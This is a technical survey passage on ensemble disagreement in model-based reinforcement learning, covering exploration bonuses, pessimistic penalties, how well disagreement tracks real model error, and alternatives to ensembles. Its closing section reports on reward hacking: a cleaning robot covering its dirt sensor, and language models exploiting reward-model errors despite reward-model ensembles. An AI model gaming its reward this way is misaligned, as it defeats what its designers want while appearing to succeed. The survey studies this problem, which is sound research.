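The guarantee is also too loose to be useful in practice. Suppose the state and action have 10 dimensions in total, the Gaussian process uses the standard smooth kernel (the function that sets how similar it expects nearby outputs to be), and every constant in the bound is 1. The bound then allows an average loss above one point per episode until more than 10^70 episodes have passed. The theorem supports the form of the objective, but the experiments have to show whether the objective works at realistic scale.

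### Three more agents that reward disagreement

Recent agents differ in what they reward and in whether the bonus survives into deployment:

| Agent | What earns the bonus | What acts at test time |
|---|---|---|
| UBP2 | Disagreement about reward, dynamics and value | Policy network without a bonus |
| SOMBRL | Disagreement about dynamics | The policy that explored |
| EpicWorldModel | Variation among sampled futures | Planner with the bonus |
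| RECON | Disagreement about dynamics in recoverable states | A separate, penalised policy |

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) simplify H-UCRL in *SOMBRL*. Their agent imagines rollouts with the mean dynamics model and adds λ times the size of the ensemble's disagreement to the reward at every step, so it does not need to search over plausible models. They prove that, for a large enough λ, the resulting score is an upper bound on the true return. The proof mirrors MOPO's, in which subtracting a large enough penalty gives a lower bound. On two small tasks with Gaussian process models, H-UCRL took about three times as much computing time as SOMBRL and performed worse.

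Sukhija and colleagues then added the bonus to existing agents. With Dreamer, which learns from images, it made little difference on most tasks but helped on Finger Spin and on the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer alone scored nothing. They also tested it on a radio-controlled car that had to learn to park with a drift. With a sparse reward, the agent with the bonus solved the task in 20 real episodes, while the agent without it succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay still. In simulation, the two performed alike when the reward was dense.

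Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, reward a different quantity, the variance among several possible futures sampled from one network. Their planner minimises the distance to a goal latent minus β times this variance. The variance reflects what the robot cannot currently observe rather than missing training data. A robot that cannot see where the fridge is will predict varied futures however many kitchens it has trained on, and it can only find out by looking around. The same uncertainty arises in every new kitchen, so the variance bonus should be used during deployment.

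The bonus helped when the robot could see less than half of the goal at the start, raising its successes from 1 of 6 episodes to 5 of 6. When the goal was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 of 22 to 19 of 22. Over all 39 episodes the bonus added only two successes, so the evidence is weak, though the effect is in the expected direction. Most of the improvement over an earlier model, which succeeded 13 times, came from predicting several futures rather than from the bonus.

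*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) both penalises and rewards disagreement in one agent, RECON, which imitates an expert from demonstrations. An imitation score U_E measures how expert-like a state and action look. The main policy maximises U_E − 10d, where d is the disagreement of the dynamics heads. A second policy, the explorer, maximises U_E + 10dg, where g lies between 0 and 1 and estimates whether the main policy could recover from the state the explorer reaches. To compute g, RECON rolls the main policy forward five steps in the model and checks whether its behaviour looks expert-like again. The explorer controls 150 steps of each 500-step episode, and only the main policy acts at test time.

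CMIL, an earlier agent, is a useful comparison because it trains the same penalised policy but also uses it to collect data. With three seeds per task, RECON raised the return on Walker Run from 421 to 594 and success on PointMaze from 41% to 100%. The two were about equal on Hopper Stand, and success on Handle Press fell from 75% to 70%. Removing the factor g but keeping the explorer's bonus made performance worse later in training, most clearly on Walker Run and PointMaze. Disagreement alone led the explorer to unfamiliar states that were of little use for the task.

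### Changing the sign or splitting the policy

RECON's two policies have precedents in agents without planners. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism* (2021), Moskovitz and colleagues let the agent choose its degree of optimism by trial and error during training, favouring settings after which its returns improve. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended H-UCRL to an agent that faces an adversary. The extended algorithm selects the agent's policy by its highest plausible return and the adversary's by the lowest. Both estimates come from one dynamics model and differ only in whether η maximises or minimises the return.

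Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) use separate policies for collecting experience and computing value targets in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization*. An optimistic policy collects experience using the maximum over several value networks, while a pessimistic policy is used to compute the targets from the minimum. The agent periodically copies the optimistic policy's parameters into the pessimistic one. The paper reports better results than earlier agents on 14 of 18 DeepMind Control tasks.

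BRO's explorer follows an upper estimate of the value, while a second policy supplies the actions for the value targets, which use the mean. Removing the explorer reduced final performance by about 10%. Optimistic exploration helped when the value network had about 1 or 5 million parameters, but not when it had 26 million. A bonus can therefore compensate for a weakness that a larger network doesn't have, and a gain measured on a small agent may not carry over to a larger one.

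### When each sign is justified

A disagreement bonus is worthwhile only if the agent will observe the result. This is true of the acting planner but not of reanalyze, so Evers and colleagues penalise disagreement only in reanalyze. The observation must also reduce the disagreement. If the heads disagree because the outcome is random or because the network can't represent it, the agent can keep returning to the same place without learning anything.

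Whether the information is worth gathering depends on how much a mistake loses and how much interaction remains. Suppose plan A always returns 100, plan B returns either 66.5 or 113.5 with equal probability, and one trial reveals which. B has a mean of 90 and a spread of 23.5. Trying B loses 10 points on average compared with A. Half the time, B turns out to be better and gains 13.5 points at every later decision, so the average gain is 6.75 points per decision. The trial is therefore worthwhile if at least two more decisions follow.

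If the bad outcome also damages the robot, and that damage is equivalent to losing 250 points, the trial's average loss rises to 135 points and the agent needs 20 later decisions to break even. An agent with no decisions left should never give up reward for information, so there is reason to remove the bonus at deployment unless the information helps within the same episode, as it does in EpicWorldModel's kitchens.

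The choice between a penalty and a bonus depends on more than the number of trials. The robot arm that Feng, Hansen and colleagues trained with a penalty had 20 online trials, as many as the car that learned to park with a bonus. The arm started with 120 to 216 recorded attempts, so its heads probably already agreed about some useful plans. The car had to discover a sparse reward, and without a bonus it mostly stayed put. The earlier inequalities imply that pessimism is safe when the heads agree about the best plan and optimism is better when they don't.

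The arm was probably also in the second situation when the target object was changed, and it never succeeded in that test. Repeating the test with the sign of the penalty reversed would show whether a bonus can help a robot that starts with recordings of a slightly different task.

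## How well disagreement tracks real error

Penalties, minimums and exploration bonuses all rely on the heads disagreeing where they are wrong, but the heads don't disagree when they all make the same error. Suppose a plan would return 90 and all five heads overestimate its return by 40. The mean and minimum are both 130 and the spread is 0, so the plan beats plan A for every λ and also under the minimum.

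Real heads fall between this case and fully independent errors. A penalty can still work if the spread is larger on plans with larger errors. Researchers therefore test this with the rank correlation between spread and error, which is 1 when the two put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

### Why heads agree when they are wrong

The heads of a TD-MPC agent take the same latent as input and learn from the same replay data. If the encoder maps a dry floor and a wet floor to the same latent, no head can distinguish them. If the only stumble in the buffer is one the robot recovered from, every head learns that stumbling is safe.

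The value heads in an ensemble usually learn from the same target, which hides uncertainty about the future. Suppose state s leads to state s′ with no reward, and the buffer contains nothing after s′. Two heads value s′ at 90 and 110, a standard deviation of 10. With γ = 0.99 and a common target based on their mean, both heads learn a value of 99 for s, so the standard deviation there is zero. If each head learned from its own estimate of s′, they would learn 89.1 and 108.9, and the standard deviation at s would be 9.9. A plan that ends at s therefore looks certain under the common target, although its value depends entirely on what happens after s′, where there is no data. TD-MPC2, MRS.Q and EfficientTDMPC all use a common target.

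That leaves the starting weights, whose influence fades as training goes on.

### Ways to keep heads different

**Separate targets.** Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give every value network its own starting weights and its own slowly updated target network. Network j learns from

y_j = r + γ[Q̄_j(s′, a′) − β₁d(s′, a′)],

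where Q̄_j is that network's own target copy and d is the spread of the ensemble. They also lower the values of actions that the policy proposes but the data may lack, with a penalty that fades during training. In a two-dimensional illustration, the spread was small near the data and shrank over a wider area when they added data from other tasks. That is evidence that the spread follows missing data, which is weaker than evidence that it follows error.

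PETS trains each network on a random resample of the recordings. A resample of the original size leaves out any given transition about 37% of the time. If a situation occurs once in the data, there is an 89% chance that some of five networks train on it and others don't. If it occurs ten times, practically every network trains on it. Resampling therefore adds disagreement about rare situations, but it does little for entirely new ones because no resample contains them.

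To keep value networks from growing alike, Sheikh and Bölöni add a diversity loss that rewards inequality between the sizes of the networks' weights, measured with formulas such as the Gini coefficient. The best regularised agents eventually earned at least twice the return of the others on the game Pixelcopter, and at least 50% more on Asterix. The comparison favours the method because it shows the best of five formulas for each game. Unequal weights also don't guarantee different predictions, because in a network with ReLU units, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged. The gradient term of An and colleagues acts directly on the predictions.

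Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, trained ten networks on a small regression task with clustered data. The spread of the networks' predictions collapsed in the gaps between clusters. To prevent this, they add a random prior, a fixed random function g_i, to each head. During training, the rest of the head learns to cancel g_i where there are data, but g_i remains where there are none. They build g_i from random cosine waves, whose length scale sets how quickly uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

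In value learning, the random function causes a new problem by adding γg_i(s′, a′) − g_i(s, a) to the reward in every target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore train the mean value, the part that cancels the random function, and the propagated uncertainty with separate losses. On a cart-pole task with a fixed policy, the resulting uncertainty correlated better with the value error than under ordinary temporal-difference learning, at every length scale they tried. Priors of this kind help where data are missing, but not where the data or the targets cause the same error in every head.

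### Early comparisons with true model error

The first careful comparison of uncertainty measures comes from offline learning in physical state space. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, computed six measures from the same ensembles and compared each with the true error in the predicted next state. They ran two tests on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper:

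- In the transfer test, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on data that other policies had collected.
- In the exploitation test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined states and actions in the simulator.

The table gives the rank correlations with the true error:

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
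|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted randomness (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

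The standard deviation, which here includes the randomness each model predicts, ranked errors best or tied for best in every column. MOPO's measure did nearly as well, even though it estimates only randomness and these simulators are deterministic. Two measures based on the full predicted distributions were nearly useless for ranking errors.

Lu and colleagues also found that uncertainty tracked model error better than it tracked distance from the data. Models were sometimes confident far from the data, which is desirable if they extrapolate correctly there, since a penalty should steer the planner away from model errors, not from novelty itself.

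Exploitation weakened every useful measure on HalfCheetah but had little effect on Hopper. But the exploiting policies were trained without a penalty, so their training did not discourage high uncertainty. A planner that subtracts the spread searches for plans with a high estimate and a low spread. These include plans on which all the models make the same large error, so the correlation between spread and real error could be lower among the plans it scores highest than any figure in the table.

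### Measurements in latent models

Latent models add a difficulty because neither their predictions nor their errors are in physical units. To address this, two recent studies train small networks, called probes, to estimate physical quantities from the latent.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three model families on a simulated running robot: TD-MPC2; LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards; and PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a frozen image encoder. The PreJEPA ensemble resembles a set of dynamics heads because its five predictors share the encoder and start from different weights. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors for DINO-WM, a model of the same kind as PreJEPA, on different resamples of the data. Their task was to move a T-shaped block with a round pusher.

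| Model | Test | Rank correlation of disagreement with error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Error at the end of a rollout | 0.78 | Vakalis |
| LeWorldModel | Error at the end of a rollout | 0.42 | Vakalis |
| PreJEPA | Feature error, data from the task policy | 0.68 | Vakalis |
| PreJEPA | Feature error, data from random behaviour | 0.03 | Vakalis |
| DINO-WM | Error in the block's position, one step ahead | 0.56 | Khan and Šiljak |
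| DINO-WM | Error in the block's position, by step 15 of a rollout | 0.22 | Khan and Šiljak |

The figure for TD-MPC2 is encouraging, but it comes from three training runs on one task. Vakalis calls the signal the architecture's "native" disagreement, which could mean the spread of one agent's five value heads or the difference between separately trained agents. Only the first meaning would directly support the penalties that TD-MPC planners use.

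The PreJEPA result is worse for a penalty because disagreement ranked errors well on familiar behaviour but not at all on random behaviour, where a planner most needs a warning. Vakalis tried to fix this by averaging disagreement with a score for distance from the training data. The combination helped slightly within PreJEPA, but it lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76 on TD-MPC2 and from 0.42 to 0.39 on LeWorldModel.

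The decline with depth in DINO-WM matters less for agents that plan three to six steps ahead than for agents with long rollouts, such as Dreamer, which learns its policy from imagined rollouts. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trained five extra networks to predict Dreamer's next latent and followed 50-step rollouts on four DeepMind Control tasks. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in predicted body positions kept growing. The model also systematically overestimated rewards.

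Berger and colleagues think the rollouts drift back towards latents similar to those in the training data, where the networks agree, even if the real robot would be somewhere else. Their evidence for the drift is a set of two-dimensional projections, which they treat as qualitative. In Khan and Šiljak's model, disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, so the same drift didn't occur. The ranking still decayed, so drift can't be the only reason disagreement fails on long rollouts.

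### When the world changes after training

Khan and Šiljak also changed the physics in the middle of a rollout. For each change they compared the next-step predictions with those of an otherwise identical rollout. "Surprise" in the table is the gap between the predicted latent and the encoding of the frame that really followed:

| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
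| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Unexpected shove of 80 pixels, at the moment it happens | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

Disagreement fell on the slippery floor, even though errors nearly tripled. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of normal rollouts flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block was visible in the model's input, disagreement was still 26% below normal. Its largest rise, 13%, came from a change in lighting that did not affect the physics.

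The failure occurred because the predictors did not use the block's motion. Their input includes the last three frames, which is enough to infer how the block is sliding. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removes all motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the one-step latent error by less than 3%, both for their three predictors and for the original released model. The predictors didn't need motion information in training, because the friction never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it.

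More heads, or more varied heads, would not fix this, because none of them would have learned to use the relevant evidence. In general, an ensemble's disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about a distinction its members never learned. The experiment covers one task, and the three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the released model, so the size of the effects may differ on other tasks or with longer training.

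Surprise did respond to all three changes in the table. But a robot can measure surprise only after acting, so it can't use it to compare imagined plans. The robot could instead use surprise to decide when to stop trusting the penalty or when to raise λ.

### Value heads and dynamics heads

Disagreement between dynamics heads is a distance between latents, and the scale of the latents is arbitrary. Normalising the latent, as TD-MPC2 does, fixes the scale but doesn't show which directions matter.

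Two very different latents can have the same value. If one dynamics head predicts that a robot passes an obstacle on the left and another predicts the right, the latents are far apart, but both may lead to a return of 100. Penalising the distance between them would make the planner reject a good plan. Conversely, if one head predicts that a foot lands just on a ledge and another predicts that it lands just off, the latents may be close, but the returns could be 100 and 40.

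Vakalis found that direction matters in practice. In three LeWorldModel checkpoints, the predicted effect of an action on the whole latent pointed almost the same way as the real effect, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted effect that determines running speed was nearly at right angles to the real one and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Those predictions would have scored well on a distance measure over the whole latent.

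The spread of return estimates avoids this problem of units, and with several dynamics heads it also reflects their disagreement. Suppose one of EfficientTDMPC's four dynamics heads predicts a fall with a return of 60, the other three predict a landing with a return of 100, and the two value heads agree on the return of each outcome. The spread over the eight estimates is 17, all of it from disagreement among the dynamics heads.

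The spread of returns can also miss real error. EfficientTDMPC trains its value heads on the same target from all four dynamics heads' latents, so they learn to give similar values even when the latents differ. This is correct on stored sequences, where the true value is the same for all four. On new sequences, the value heads may still give similar values when the differences matter.

Accurate rewards don't rule out bad dynamics either. Vakalis compared five released TD-MPC2 models of different sizes and found that those with larger errors in predicted physical quantities tended to have lower returns on the running task, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The reward heads' error was small in all five models. The largest model had one of the best reward fits, but its physical predictions were the worst and its return collapsed. The evidence comes from only five models trained with one recipe,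 so the pattern may not hold generally, but an agent that monitored only its reward heads would have missed the problem.

### Alternatives to an ensemble

A Bayesian last layer replaces several heads with one head whose final weights have a probability distribution. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, use one to predict the next latent. Let φ be the vector of features that the network computes from a latent and an action, and let Φ be the matrix of these features over all the data. The variance of the prediction is

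(1 + φᵀSφ) · Σ, where S = (αI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹.

Σ is the noise in the environment, and α sets the prior uncertainty in the weights. The term φᵀSφ is the part that more data would reduce.

Suppose α = 1 and the data contain 99 examples, all with features (1, 0). Then S is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The predictive variance is 1% above the noise variance for a new input with features (1, 0) and twice the noise variance for one with features (0, 1). The calculation needs one network and one matrix product per prediction.

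However, it treats the features as exact. If the network wrongly maps an unfamiliar situation to (1, 0), the extra variance is 1%, the same as for a familiar situation. A shared encoder causes the same failure. S also depends only on which inputs the agent has seen, not on how well the model predicted their outcomes.

Nuijten and de Vries reward plans for the information they are expected to bring, so uncertainty is a bonus instead of a penalty. Their measure of information doesn't change if the agent relabels its latent coordinates, so it avoids the problem with latent distance. In its tenth episode, their agent kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps and a cart-pole for 89%, more than PETS did even when PETS had an exploration bonus tuned for each task. Without the information terms, their agent failed to reach the goal in that episode on three of the four tasks, although random actions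 could reach it. The uncertainty was therefore good enough to guide exploration, but these results don't show whether it would make a good penalty.

Other methods also save computation:

- *Dropout.* *Look Before Leap* (2025) switches off random units of one dynamics network at planning time and uses the variation between repeated predictions as the uncertainty.
- *A small side ensemble.* *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) leaves a large world model as it is and trains several light networks to predict its latents. The side networks may agree at points where the large model is wrong, and Berger and colleagues' measurements come from an ensemble of this type.

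Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, test how easily a trained model's ranking of two policies can be reversed. They adjust the latent dynamics by gradient descent until the worse policy looks better than the good one, while keeping predictions along the good policy's path as close as possible to the original model's. If a tiny adjustment is enough, the data barely support the ranking.

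The experiment used a small U-shaped maze, and the search succeeded by finding a model that let the agent pass through a wall. It first reversed the ranking after 165 iterations for a model trained for 100 epochs and after 1,506 iterations for one trained for 500 epochs. The search looks for a hole in the wall directly, but the five heads of an ensemble are arbitrary models that fit the data, and nothing guarantees that one of them has the hole. The search is far too slow to run at every decision because it uses 128 sampled starting points in each of 2,500 iterations. The experiment also varied only the length of training on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show how more data affects the difficulty of reversing the ranking.

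### Errors in the reward itself

The errors discussed so far are differences between a prediction and what the environment would return. Ensemble disagreement cannot detect another kind of error, in which the reward misstates what the designers want. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points whenever its dirt sensor reads zero. Covering the sensor also earns 10, though the designers would give it 0. The heads may disagree about this reward at first, but after the robot has covered the sensor a few times, they all predict 10, which matches the recorded reward. More data reduces their disagreement without correcting the reward.

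UBP2 is designed to learn its reward from human judgements. Disagreement among its reward heads can reflect uncertainty about which segment the judge would prefer, but it cannot detect errors in the judge's preferences.

The clearest evidence comes from language models. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking), much as a planner exploits errors in its value heads. The corresponding remedy is to use several reward models.

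The classic study of reward model ensembles is *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), which reports in its subtitle that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the study found that ensembling does not remove errors the reward models share. Ensembles did better when their members already differed before fine-tuning on the comparisons, but models with related data, architectures and preference judgements can share weaknesses, which optimisation then exploits.

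*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the reward models are unbiased, the true reward of the trained language model approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n for n reward models, so four times as many models halve the shortfall. Models that start from the same base model may not meet this condition, because their errors can be correlated. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensemble members with their own low-rank adapters, which are small trainable changes to a network's weights, protected better against reward hacking than linear heads on a common network. Value heads in TD-MPC agents are closer to the linear heads, because they all take the same encoder's latent as input.

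Even averaging quite different evaluators may not keep a reward aligned with accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems, rewarding it with the average approval of four models: itself and three frozen models from other developers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose at first but then fell while the average approval kept rising.

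That experiment used the neutral objective, so it doesn't show whether the four evaluators disagreed about the wrong answers they rated highly. If they did, subtracting the spread or taking the minimum might have delayed the decline, but if they agreed, only a check against correct answers could have detected it.
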